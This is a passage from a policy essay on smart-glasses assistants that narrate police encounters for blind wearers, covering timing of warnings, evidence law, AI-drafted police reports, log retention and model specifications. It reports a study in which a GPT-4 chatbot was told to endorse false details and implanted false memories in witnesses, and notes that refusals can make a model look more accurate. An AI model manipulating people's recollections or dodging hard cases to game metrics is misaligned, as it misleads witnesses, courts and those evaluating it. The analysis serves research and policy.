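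Consent rules written for ordinary photographs don't work well here either. The Be My Eyes terms say that users who intentionally submit pictures of other people to its AI must have those people's permission for the AI to process their faces, but users can't get that permission from everyone in view during an arrest.

Officers wear badge numbers so that the public can identify them, and a sighted witness can write the number down. If a blind wearer asks for the number and the camera shows it clearly, the assistant should read it out. If some digits are blurred, it should say which ones, because a wrong digit could lead to a complaint against someone else.

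### How refusals can distort a test

Mustafa and Husain chose not to retry with different instructions if a model refused to describe police footage, because working round its safety behaviour wouldn't show how it behaves in real use. If an output was in the wrong format, they allowed up to two more attempts, and scored it as empty if those also failed. They don't report how many refusals there were.

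That number matters because a model can appear more accurate by answering less. Suppose a model reports 40 events and eight are unsupported, a rate of 20 percent. If it refuses to describe the hardest recordings, it might report only 30 events, three of them unsupported, and the rate would fall to 10 percent even though the model is no better at recognizing events. Mustafa and Husain recommend reading the unsupported-event rate together with event F1, which also counts missed events. A blind wearer would also benefit from knowing the refusal rate and whether it rises when someone in the recording is wearing a uniform.

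### The right to record, and orders to step back

In the United States, people have a fairly strong right to film police in public. In 2007 Simon Glik filmed officers with his phone as they arrested a man on Boston Common. They arrested him too, partly under a law against secret audio recording. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected his filming. Most federal appeals courts now recognise this right, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on it directly. The right protects the wearer only from the government, so it doesn't require Meta or Google to describe what the camera shows.

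Section 201 of Germany's criminal code makes it an offence to record someone's non-public speech without permission, and German courts have disagreed about whether this covers what officers say during a street stop. Glasses that record audio could therefore expose a wearer to prosecution there, even if recording images alone would not.

Even where filming is legal, the wearer can't always choose where to stand. A Florida law that took effect in January 2025 makes it an offence to ignore a warning and come or stay within 25 feet of an officer on duty with intent to interfere, threaten or harass. A blind wearer may not know that an officer is talking to them, how far away the officer is, or which direction is clear. "Police are telling people to move back, and there's a kerb behind you" is much more useful at that moment than another sentence about the arrest. The assistant shouldn't assure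 the wearer that they are 25 feet away, because distance estimates from a single camera are unreliable.

Police may not be patient with someone who is blind. Katalina Durden, who is legally blind, recorded protests in 360-degree sound for people with low vision and others. She left her guide dog at home in case it got hurt, and carried a reflective red and white cane. According to Disability Rights Oregon's *Katie's Story*, which sets out her side of a legal dispute, officers shot her with pepper balls and shoved her to the ground although she had told them she was a blind member of the press.

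### From 15 to 25 seconds

In the invented scene, the shout of "gun" comes at 15 seconds, the dark object at 17, the bangs at 19 and the bystanders' shouts at 25. At the same delay and speaking pace as before, the options would sound like this:

| Option | After the shout | After the object appears | After the bangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | "Someone shouted 'gun'" | "Something dark in a hand, maybe a gun" | "Two bangs, probably shots, get down", then more about the people |
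| Observations only | "Someone shouted 'gun'" | "Something dark in a hand" | "Two bangs" |
| Safety information only | "Someone shouted 'gun', move back" | Silence | "Two bangs, get down" |
| On request, if the wearer asks at 21 seconds | Silence | Silence | "Two bangs, I can't tell from where" |
| Ten-second delay | Silence | Silence | Silence until 25 seconds, then "Someone shouted 'gun' ten seconds ago" |
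| Handing over to a human | "Calling an interpreter" | Silence | A description of the current scene, if someone has answered |
| Refusal | "I can't describe this" | Silence | Silence |

The full description becomes a problem at 19 seconds, because "Something dark in a hand, maybe a gun" would last until 20.6 and the assistant would have to cut it short to warn about the bangs. The ten-second delay is worse, since the wearer would hear about the shout six seconds after the bangs. If the assistant refuses, the wearer at least knows it has stopped describing the scene, but it should still give warnings.

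For these ten seconds, safety information with further description on request is the best choice:

- From 15.4 to 17.4 seconds, the assistant says "Someone shouted 'gun', move back". The wearer may have heard the shout, but could have missed it in the noise.
- From 17.4 to 19.4 seconds, it says nothing. Without the earlier warning, "something dark in a hand" would be worth saying because it would give the wearer a reason to move. Here the wearer already has one, and needs to hear any order from the police.
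- From 19.4 to 21 seconds, it says "Two bangs, get down".
- From 21 to 25 seconds, it stays quiet unless the wearer asks a question, the police give an order or a new danger appears.

If the wearer asks at 21 seconds what the assistant saw, it can reply, "Something dark in a hand, I couldn't see whose." The reply would take 3.6 of the ten seconds, leaving the other 6.4 for listening, and would end as the bystanders start to shout.

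## What happens to the description after the event?

In the invented street scene, the wearer asks at 21 seconds what the assistant saw, and it answers, "Something dark in a hand, I couldn't see whose." That evening, the wearer might text a friend that "he had something in his hand". Two days later, they might tell an investigator, "I saw something in his hand." By then the wearer has attributed the hand to the man and left out that the detail came from the glasses. They may have been honest throughout, because people shorten what they pass on and often forget where they learned a detail.

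### What the wearer remembers

Details that people learn after an event can alter how they recall it. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. *False memories to fake news* (2026) mentions a classic demonstration in which people who had seen a stop sign came to remember a yield sign. The effect has held up better than the 1974 finding about crash verbs.

Witnesses can also pick up details from each other, which is known as memory conformity. Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) showed the two people in each pair videos of the same event filmed from different angles, so each person saw details that the other didn't. Both thought they had watched the same video. Among those who discussed the video with their partner, 71 percent later reported at least one detail that only their partner could have seen.

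Witnesses in real investigations also pick up details from each other. After a man stabbed the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003, witnesses waited together in a room, where one of them mentioned a camouflage jacket. Others repeated this detail to the police, who searched for a man dressed that way. Security video showed that the killer had worn something else.

An assistant could influence people's accounts of an event as a talkative witness can. If two people standing side by side wear identical glasses, both might hear the same mistake from the assistant and report it separately. An investigator could easily take their matching reports for independent confirmation.

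The most direct evidence about AI comes from an experiment on witness interviews. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group of 50 went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a camera where the robbers had left their car, although they had arrived on foot.

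Some participants answered in a written survey and some answered a chatbot with a fixed script. The rest answered a chatbot running GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to endorse the false details. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this didn't match the records. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo. The table shows the share of the five false details that people accepted:

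| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that endorsed false details | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot's misleading questions alone raised the rate of false memories 16 points above the control group's, and the endorsements added about ten more. After a week, the gap between the endorsing chatbot and the control group had narrowed from about 26 points to 16, because the control group had formed false memories too, perhaps from the test itself. People who had talked to the endorsing chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group.

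This is an early result from one video, and a chatbot built to mislead is close to a worst case. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, 180 people read an article and some then discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading chatbot produced more false memories than a misleading written summary. No one seems to have independently replicated the witness experiment.

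Both studies are more like a conversation with the assistant after the event than like live narration. A wearer who asks an hour later, "He had a gun, didn't he?" is in much the same position as Chan's participants. The assistant should repeat word for word what it said at the time, not compose a new description to suit the question.

Nobody seems to have tested how people remember an event when a device narrates it as it happens. The voice might distract a sighted wearer from the scene. A blind wearer, who has no visual memory for the narration to distort, might lose track of which details they heard in the street and which came from the glasses. Chan's experiment used a silent video, so it can't show how well people keep the two apart. Even a clear spoken correction may not be enough, since false claims can keep influencing people's reasoning after a retraction, according to *Dialogues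 with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025).

### Police reports that an AI drafts

The closest existing practice is using AI to draft police reports. The best-known product is Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon launched in 2024. In the version that researchers first tested, the software transcribed the camera's audio and the officer entered basic facts, such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested. GPT-4 then wrote a narrative. Axon says the drafts contain gaps for the officer to fill and can include deliberate errors to find. The officer must edit the draft, approve it and confirm that it is accurate.

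Draft One works from the transcript alone. If an officer shouts "stop resisting", the model receives the accusation but no image showing whether the person resisted. If nobody mentions a punch, the draft may leave it out. During training for one trial, officers learned to say their actions and observations aloud, because this made the drafts more accurate and detailed. This practice also means an officer's characterisations can go directly into the report.

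Other sounds can also end up in a draft report. In Heber City, Utah, a draft said that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) cites the case as an example of AI invention. An unsupported "he resisted" would be harder to notice, because it looks like an ordinary sentence in a police report.

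Axon's publicity for Draft One quoted an officer who said it cut report-writing time by 82 percent. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire, by randomly assigning 85 officers to use Draft One or write as usual. Across 755 reports, the software made no significant difference to writing time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped it after three months because reviewing the drafts used up the time saved, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. Fort Collins, Colorado, by contrast, reported eight minutes per report with the software and 23 without, according to KQED. But that comparison was not randomised, so officers may have used the software for simpler cases.

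Evidence on accuracy is thinner. In a later experiment, Adams et al. gave 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 experienced police supervisors. The supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, yet approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22 percent. These ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed, not whether they matched the recordings. Still, the results suggest that a supervisor's approval is a weak safeguard. Axon (2024) reports that its drafts did well on measures such as completeness and neutrality in its own blind study, but the company has an obvious interest in the result.

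The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, objects most strongly to the effect on officers' memories, a problem it considers unsolvable even in theory. An officer who reads a fluent draft before writing anything may no longer be able to separate it from their own memory. The Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant whose draft included the colour of a car, which another officer had mentioned but he didn't remember hearing. He was pleased, and the detail may well have been right. But if he signed the report as his own account, a court could mistake his colleague's observation for his.

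Reviewers also need to remember enough to correct a draft. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes this point about the AI transcripts of conversations with victims that Hertfordshire police in England tried and stopped using. Officers are unlikely to remember a whole conversation, and checking the transcript against the audio takes a long time.

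In 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, said they would not accept police narratives drafted by AI, because an officer who missed an error could certify something false. The prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has urged caution as more Michigan police departments adopt AI drafting tools, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

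Drafts are also hard to check later. An EFF investigation in Techdirt's *Axon’s Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025) found that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so nobody could see which words came from the AI. Axon replies in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that officers remain responsible for every report and that police have long kept only the final version. That is a fair description of the old practice, but those discarded drafts contained only the officer's own mistakes, not an AI's.

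Two states have responded with different rules:

| | California, SB 524 | Utah, SB 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | On every page, naming the AI program | A disclaimer in the report |
| Officer's duty | Sign to verify that the facts are true | Certify that they checked its accuracy |
| First AI draft | Agency keeps it as long as the report | No requirement to keep it |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which footage | None required |

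California's rule is much more useful to someone disputing a report, because they can compare the draft with the final version and the recording. Neither law seems to cover an officer who hears "he's reaching for something" from a pair of glasses and types it into a report they write themselves, because the AI didn't generate the report.

### Could a US court admit the narration?

In a US federal court, an ordinary witness can normally testify only about what they personally perceived. A blind wearer could therefore describe hearing two bangs and could perhaps repeat the glasses' description of a dark object, but could not testify from personal knowledge that the object was there.

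Repeating the assistant's words in court probably isn't hearsay under the federal rules, though it resembles it. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. But the federal definition covers only statements by a person, and courts have usually treated a machine's output as something else. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI. A stranger's remark about a gun could therefore be harder to get into evidence than the same remark from a wearable assistant.

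According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely stops a victim or officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He wants to close this gap by treating AI statements as hearsay and letting courts use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

One of those exceptions, the "present sense impression", would closely fit live narration. It lets a court admit a description of an event that someone gives while perceiving it or immediately afterwards, on the theory that the speaker has had no time to forget or make up a lie. But speed is a poor reason to trust an AI model's description, because the model's main problems are misperceiving and inventing things, and it can do both in under a second.

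The exception may not help if the wearer repeats the assistant's words aloud. Suppose the glasses say "he has a gun" and a blind wearer shouts the same thing. The shout can be hearsay because a human made the statement. The exception requires the speaker to have perceived the event, but the wearer only heard the assistant describe it.

Attribution matters in court too. If the assistant says "An officer says he reached for a weapon", a lawyer can see that the sentence contains an officer's statement and object to that part as hearsay. If the assistant says only "He reached for a weapon", the claim appears to come from the camera, and the lawyer may not think to object.

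An officer who shot a man might testify that the glasses had said "he has a gun", to explain why the officer was afraid. That testimony is not hearsay, because it is offered to show how the statement affected the officer, not to prove that the man had a gun. The court would still have to consider whether the glasses had really said it and whether a reasonable officer would have relied on them.

Judges can still exclude evidence that is unreliable, misleading or unfairly prejudicial. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington state judge excluded a phone video that AI software had enhanced. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) discussed two state cases, including this one, in which courts found that the technology lacked general acceptance.

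Proposed federal Rule 707 would address AI evidence more directly. Its first version would have required machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony when no expert presented it. After receiving more than 70 written comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output, and would entitle the other side to advance notice.

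The committee did not release the revised draft for comment and scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest date for any version more than three years away.

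Rule 707 might not cover much live narration, because it would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it. Any bystander could say "Two officers are holding a man." The rule would be much more likely to cover a claim that two bangs were shots from a particular type of gun.

### Who could demand the logs?

A log could include the pictures and sound the model received, what it said and when. Police investigating a crime could seek a warrant to get the log from the wearer or the company. In a civil case, such as an injury lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other and subpoena people outside the case.

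Defendants in criminal cases have a harder time getting the assistant's logs. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, including evidence the police hold. That should cover logs from glasses a police department owns, but the rule is harder to apply to an officer's personal pair, whose logs are on a company's servers. A defendant could subpoena the company, but the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, stops some providers from handing over the contents of users' communications in response. How far that law covers conversations with an AI assistant is unsettled.

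Courts can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations of users who had nothing to do with the case and had expected them to be deleted. A company that promises to delete everything from the glasses after 30 days may likewise have to keep it longer.

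### What is worth keeping?

Checking a description takes more than the words. The draft note to Rule 707 tells judges to consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. For live narration, each extra record makes more checking possible and exposes more people:

| What the device keeps | What someone could check | Who it exposes |
|---|---|---|
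| Nothing | Only people's memories | Nobody |
| The spoken words and times | Whether the assistant said it | The wearer, and anyone it accused |
| Also the model version, its instructions, and the frames and sound it received | Whether the evidence supported the words | People whose faces or voices it captured |
| Also the full video | What the assistant missed | Everyone in view, in more detail |

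The model version matters because companies update their models, so a test of the glasses a year later may reveal little about how they behaved during the event. Even the same version may word its answer differently the second time. The saved description and camera frames are therefore better evidence than a rerun.

For a contested event, keeping only the assistant's words could be the worst option. This approach resembles the reported Meta proposal to keep extracted information without the raw footage. If the assistant wrongly said that a man had a gun, the log would preserve the accusation without the footage that could disprove it.

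But the pictures can also hurt people. A log from a protest could help the authorities identify people who attended, including some who never knew the glasses were on. It might also reveal where the wearer lives or who they were with. A wearer who started the narration to get home safely could end up supplying evidence against a friend. Thieves and hackers could want the log too, and a blind wearer who uses the assistant all day would have a much longer log than a sighted wearer who uses it occasionally.

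The third row of the table is probably the best default for a civilian's glasses, provided the log stays encrypted on the wearer's device and is deleted after about a week unless the wearer saves it. At one frame a second, the 40-second scene needs only about 40 pictures. If the software redacts faces before the model receives the frames, the log can keep the redacted versions, because those are what the model used.

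A shorter period would protect bystanders better, but disputes take time to appear. Prosecutors charged Julio Sosa Celis two days after an agent shot him in Minneapolis, so a log kept for only 24 hours would already have been deleted. Automatic deletion also means the wearer doesn't have to decide under pressure whether to delete the log. Someone who deletes a log by hand after learning of an investigation could face a charge of destroying evidence.

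Glasses that an officer uses on duty need stricter rules. The department should control the log and keep it for as long as it keeps body-camera footage of the same event, and the officer should not be able to delete it. Officers have powers of arrest and force that other wearers lack, and an officer who says "the glasses told me he was armed" is using the narration to justify what they did.

If a log survives, investigators should ask for the wearer's own account before playing the log, because hearing it again could change what the wearer remembers. For each important detail, they should also ask whether the wearer saw it, heard it in the street or heard it from the glasses.

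## How could the right behaviour be written into a model's rules?

AI companies write documents that set out how their models should behave, and use them in training. The most detailed public examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Google use their own models in their glasses, but other companies build products on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Be My Eyes did with GPT-4. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules can therefore affect what a blind person hears in the street.

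### What the published rules cover

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes an objective point of view the default for an assistant. On sensitive topics, the assistant should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a source. That would keep "riot" out of a description unless the assistant attributed the word to someone. The facts in an answer also shouldn't change with the user's phrasing, which would help with loaded questions such as "Why did he hit the officer?"

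OpenAI ranks confident right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, no answer, hedged wrong answers and confident wrong answers. The ranking doesn't specify how much better each is than the next, so it can't settle whether "maybe a gun" is better than silence when most of the objects flagged as guns are something else, as in the earlier example. "Something dark in his hand" avoids this problem because it is true whether or not the object is a gun.

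Some of OpenAI's advice conflicts during an arrest. OpenAI wants assistants to express doubt more explicitly when the stakes are high, but also to keep spoken answers short and free of excessive hedging. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes are relevant when a wearer asks about something the camera missed.

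Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are stricter about misleading people with true statements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) rules out selective emphasis and misleading implication as well as outright falsehood. The Minneapolis police statement about George Floyd's death would fail that standard. Under these rules, Claude's confidence should follow the evidence even when this puts it at odds with official bodies, and Claude should by default keep its own opinions on contested political topics to itself. But the rules also count deliberately vague answers as dishonest if the aim is to avoid controversy. If an assistant had clearly seen officers take hold of a man, "There's been an altercation" would be such an answer.

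Under Google's shorter public guidelines for its Gemini app, the model should give several viewpoints on contested political topics unless the user wants a particular one, and should avoid gratuitous descriptions of violence. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. For Muse Spark, the model in its glasses, Meta seems to have published nothing comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents. Presenting both sides suits a policy question, such as one about tax, better than a question about something plainly visible, such as what a man is holding.

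None of these companies seems to have published rules for an assistant that describes violence unprompted to someone nearby. OpenAI's video examples include a blurry dog and a document with glare on it, and in both cases the user can try again. Anthropic probably has the closest principle. Askell and colleagues hold what a model volunteers to a higher standard than what someone has asked for, but they also want Claude to give basic safety information whenever life is at risk. Together, these would let an assistant say "move back" unprompted on fairly weak evidence, but require much stronger evidence before it said "he has a gun".

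### Who may change the behaviour?

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's own system messages come next, followed by instructions from developers (companies that build on the model) and then instructions from users. Guidelines are the weakest, because context alone can override them. For glasses, the developer would usually be the device maker and the user would be the wearer.

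| What OpenAI asks for | Level | Who could change it on a pair of glasses |
|---|---|---|
| The same standards in similar situations | Root | Nobody, within a conversation |
| An objective point of view | User | OpenAI, the device maker or the wearer, by explicit instruction |
| No misleading statements or omissions | User | The same |
| Prompt correction of significant errors | User | The same |
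| Expressing uncertainty | Guideline | The same, or context alone |

The rule about expressing doubt is the easiest to lose. If a device maker tells the model to keep every description under six words, the model could drop its hedges even if nobody meant to remove them. The fairness rule is much harder to change, but OpenAI illustrates it with personal traits, such as giving Mike and Maria the same mark for the same proof. It's unclear how well a model would apply it to a shove by an officer and a shove by the man under arrest.

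People in the scene have no authority over the assistant under either company's rules. If an officer shouts "stop recording", the assistant should tell the wearer, who can decide whether to obey. But these rules protect only against commands. A model can ignore every order from an officer and still conclude from "stop resisting" that the person is resisting. The software also has to distinguish the wearer's voice from everyone else's, which current models often get wrong.

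Meta and Google each make both the model and the glasses, so they can change any rule the law doesn't require and decide which rules a wearer can change.

### Three difficult customers

A police force that buys the glasses and writes the assistant's instructions could reasonably tell it never to guess about weapons. That might save lives, since many officers in the simulator experiment shot a man after hearing that he might have a gun. But the force might also tell the assistant to use "suspect" for everyone its officers hold, or "resisting" for any movement. An officer would then hear the department's conclusion from what seems to be an independent observer.

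Askell and colleagues let a business restrict Claude without giving a reason, but not in ways that cause significant harm to other people. That limit would probably rule out the second request. However, their document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. If a police force bought one of those, the published rules might not apply.

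An activist group might ask for narration that takes the protesters' side. OpenAI lets developers have its models argue one side of a matter of opinion. In one of its examples, the assistant answers as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer asked for this. Anthropic also lets businesses turn off balanced answers, for instance for debate practice. A one-sided essay does little harm if its reader knows it is one-sided, but a wearer relies on narration to find out what is happening.

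The group should still be able to choose what the assistant watches. "Tell me what the police are doing" is a sensible request from someone afraid of being hit, while "say they attacked us" asks for a conclusion before anything has happened. An assistant following the first request might still leave out a bottle that someone threw at the police a moment earlier, so it should remind the wearer what it is watching and warn about danger from any direction.

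A state could go further and pass a law requiring the assistant to call any banned demonstration a "riot". In its own consumer products, OpenAI doesn't let local versions override anything stronger than a guideline, but it makes an exception for legal compliance, which is what this state would be demanding. OpenAI does promise to be open about significant changes it makes because of local law, especially where they could affect fundamental rights.

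An assistant that has to use the state's term for an event can at least attribute it: "The government calls this a riot. People are sitting in the road." If the law forbids the second sentence, the assistant should tell the wearer that local rules limit what it can describe. A company could also withdraw the product, but blind people there would then lose its help with everything else.

### The US government's neutrality rules

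Governments can also influence models by deciding which ones to buy. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

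On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued guidance telling them to write the principles into their contracts. It gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. Sellers must provide documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report outputs that break the principles.

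Supporters see this order as a limited rule about what taxpayers should pay for. It leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else, and sellers can meet much of it through disclosure. Supporters often cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of America's founders as racially diverse. Critics, including the EFF, think the government is using its spending to influence models' output. They object to an order against ideology that names only one side's ideas, and they expect companies to drop useful work on bias to protect their contracts.

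The order's truth-seeking principle suits live narration because it calls for answers like "I couldn't see whose hand it was." The bigger problem is who decides whether a model has complied. If immigration agents wore glasses bought by their agency, and the assistant contradicted the agency's account of a shooting, the agency would be judging the assistant's neutrality in a dispute to which it was a party. No such case seems to be public. The order applies only to federal purchases, so it doesn't cover the Florida sheriffs who bought Meta's glasses, though a company may prefer to sell everyone the same model.

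### A proposed set of rules

The following rules are a proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set. When two conflict, the earlier one normally wins.

1. Warn the wearer about danger first, and say what to do.
2. Describe what the camera and microphone picked up, and name who did it if that was clear.
3. State any doubt next to the detail it affects, with the reason if there is time.
4. Name the source of a claim before repeating it.
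5. Give no verdict on whether an act was lawful, justified or criminal.
6. Correct a mistake aloud as soon as better evidence appears.
7. Apply the same standard to everyone, whatever they are wearing.

| Rule | Reason | Cost | A conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger | The wearer can act on it at once | False alarms, and less time for the rest | With rule 2 after the bangs. "Get down" comes before any account of who is where |
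| 2. Actors | Listeners need to know who did what | A mistake accuses a particular person | With rule 4 when police say "gun" and the camera clearly shows a phone. The phone comes first |
| 3. Doubt | The wearer knows which detail to check | Extra words | With rule 1 when a full explanation would delay a warning. The warning comes first |
| 4. Sources | The wearer can consider the speaker's interests | It still spreads the claim | With rule 5 when an officer says a man is under arrest for assault. The assistant can report this as the officer's statement |
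| 5. Verdicts | They depend on law and facts outside the picture | The assistant can sound evasive about obvious brutality | With rule 2 when an officer kicks a man who is lying still. The assistant must describe the kick plainly |
| 6. Correction | The wearer may repeat the mistake | It interrupts newer information | With rule 1 when a new danger appears. The warning usually comes first |
| 7. Equal treatment | Uneven wording is hard for a listener to notice | It can tempt a model into false balance | With rule 3 when the camera shows one person much better. The doubt stays uneven, and the assistant explains why |

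The order needs one exception, because Rule 1 protects the wearer, but a mistake about a weapon mostly endangers someone else. If the assistant in an officer's glasses has reported a gun and the next frame shows a phone, it should correct the mistake before saying anything else, because the officer may be about to shoot.

Equal treatment comes last because it governs how the assistant applies the other six, not because it matters least. If it came first, an assistant that had clearly seen an officer's shove might still say the officer "appears to" have shoved someone, just to match the doubt it had expressed about the other man's shove.

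Under Rule 5, the assistant won't call an event assault, but it can still describe the violence without softening it. "An officer is kneeling on his neck, and he says he can't breathe" would have told a blind person far more about George Floyd's arrest than "assault", and the officer's lawyer couldn't have called it a legal opinion. Rule 5 is still the easiest to attack, because someone who hears an officer beating a man may feel that an assistant that won't call it assault is protecting the officer. The rule is harder to defend when the wearer asks, "Can they make me leave?" The assistant can repeat the order and say which way is clear, but it shouldn't guess whether the order is lawful.

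### The invented scene from start to finish

In this transcript, the wearer is a blind bystander who has turned on a continuous session. The delay and speaking pace are the same as before. One of the sampled frames shows the dark object. At 21 seconds the wearer asks what the assistant saw, which shows that they want more than warnings.

| Seconds | What prompts it | What the assistant says | Why |
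|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–4.0 | Officers approach | "Ahead, two officers are approaching a man who's filming" | It gives the direction first, and "filming" identifies the man. It offers no reason for the approach |
| 8.4–11.2 | They take hold of him | "The officers have taken hold of him" | It names who acted and avoids both "restrained" and "attacked" |
| 12.4–14.8 | All three fall | "All three are on the ground" | Nothing shows who caused the fall |
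| 15.4–17.4 | The shout | "Someone shouted 'gun', move back" | The claim has a source, and the advice is sensible even if the claim is wrong |
| 17.4–19.4 | The dark object | Nothing | The wearer already has a reason to move, and may need to hear an order |
| 19.4–21.0 | The bangs | "Two bangs, get down" | It doesn't say that they were shots or who was responsible |
| 21.4–25.0 | The wearer's question | "Something dark in a hand, I couldn't see whose" | It leaves open both what the object was and who held it |
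| 25.4–30.6 | Bystanders shout | "People are shouting that he was only filming. I saw him filming earlier" | It confirms the filming but not the "only" |
| 40.4–47.6 | An officer speaks | "An officer says he reached for a weapon. I saw something dark in a hand, but not whose" | The officer's claim gets the same treatment as the bystanders' |

The assistant talks for 21 of the first 40 seconds, which is a lot for someone who also needs to listen. A wearer who wanted less speech could choose to hear only the two warnings, which take 3.6 seconds. The assistant should stop mid-sentence if a new danger appears or the police give an order.

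In practice, at one frame a second, the model may not receive a picture of the fall until almost a second after it happens. The assistant could then be saying "All three are on the ground" until nearly the 15.8-second mark, overlapping the shout of "gun", and would have to stop mid-sentence.

If no frame shows the object, the assistant should say at 21 seconds, "I saw nothing, but I could have missed it," and repeat this after the officer's claim at 40 seconds.

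No line applies Rule 6, because the assistant makes no mistake to correct. If it had said "He has a gun" at 17.4 seconds, it would need to correct that right after warning about the bangs. The correction, "I said gun, but I can't tell what it was," would run from 21 to 25 seconds and would have to come before any answer to the wearer's question.

### Fixed rules or the model's judgement?

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. They also think a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. A model trained to recommend professional help even when that isn't useful may learn to put covering itself above helping people. A model trained never to comment on police violence might similarly learn to avoid anything awkward for its maker.

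The proposed rules have gaps of this kind. For example, they assume that the wearer is a bystander. If officers arrest the wearer, the description "an officer has taken hold of you" is useless, and a model with good judgement would probably keep quiet so that the wearer could hear the officers' orders. If a man in plain clothes was forcing someone into a car, judgement would also help the model to mention the badge on his belt, which is a small detail but the one the wearer most needs.

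The best argument for fixed rules here also comes from Anthropic's document. It says that rules make most sense when errors could do serious harm, when a model's judgement may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three conditions apply to an arrest. A wrong word can get someone shot, and current models are poor at judging their own uncertainty even without time pressure. Officers, protesters and wearers all have reasons to push the assistant towards their own version of events.

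OpenAI argues for specific defaults partly because working everything out from broad principles on the fly is impractical and makes a model less predictable. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would leave the company judging morality on a very broad scale. This is a good reason not to let a model decide which side of an arrest deserves sympathy, but a weaker reason for the model to obey a customer who has already picked a side.

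Fixed rules are also easier to check. Anyone with a transcript can see whether a claim came with a source, but reasonable people might disagree about whether the assistant used good judgement. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's rules, and a device maker could build similar tests for narration.

The rules should probably fix how the model words its descriptions and leave what to include to its judgement. It should name sources, state doubt and avoid verdicts in the same way at every arrest. Which detail matters most and when to stop talking depend too much on the scene for a short list of rules to cover. Even these judgements work more like policies than single decisions. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. For smart glasses,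 this means considering all the scenes in which someone might be holding a dark object, which is usually a phone or a wallet.

Whichever approach a company takes, it can change its rules later. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic's document doesn't say who has to approve changes. A small edit, such as allowing the word "resisting" whenever someone pulls an arm away, could alter what thousands of wearers hear at a protest. OpenAI publishes dated summaries of its updates. Makers of glasses should do the same and keep every old version public, so that a court could find out which rules a pair was using on the day of a shooting.

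## How could the behaviour be tested?

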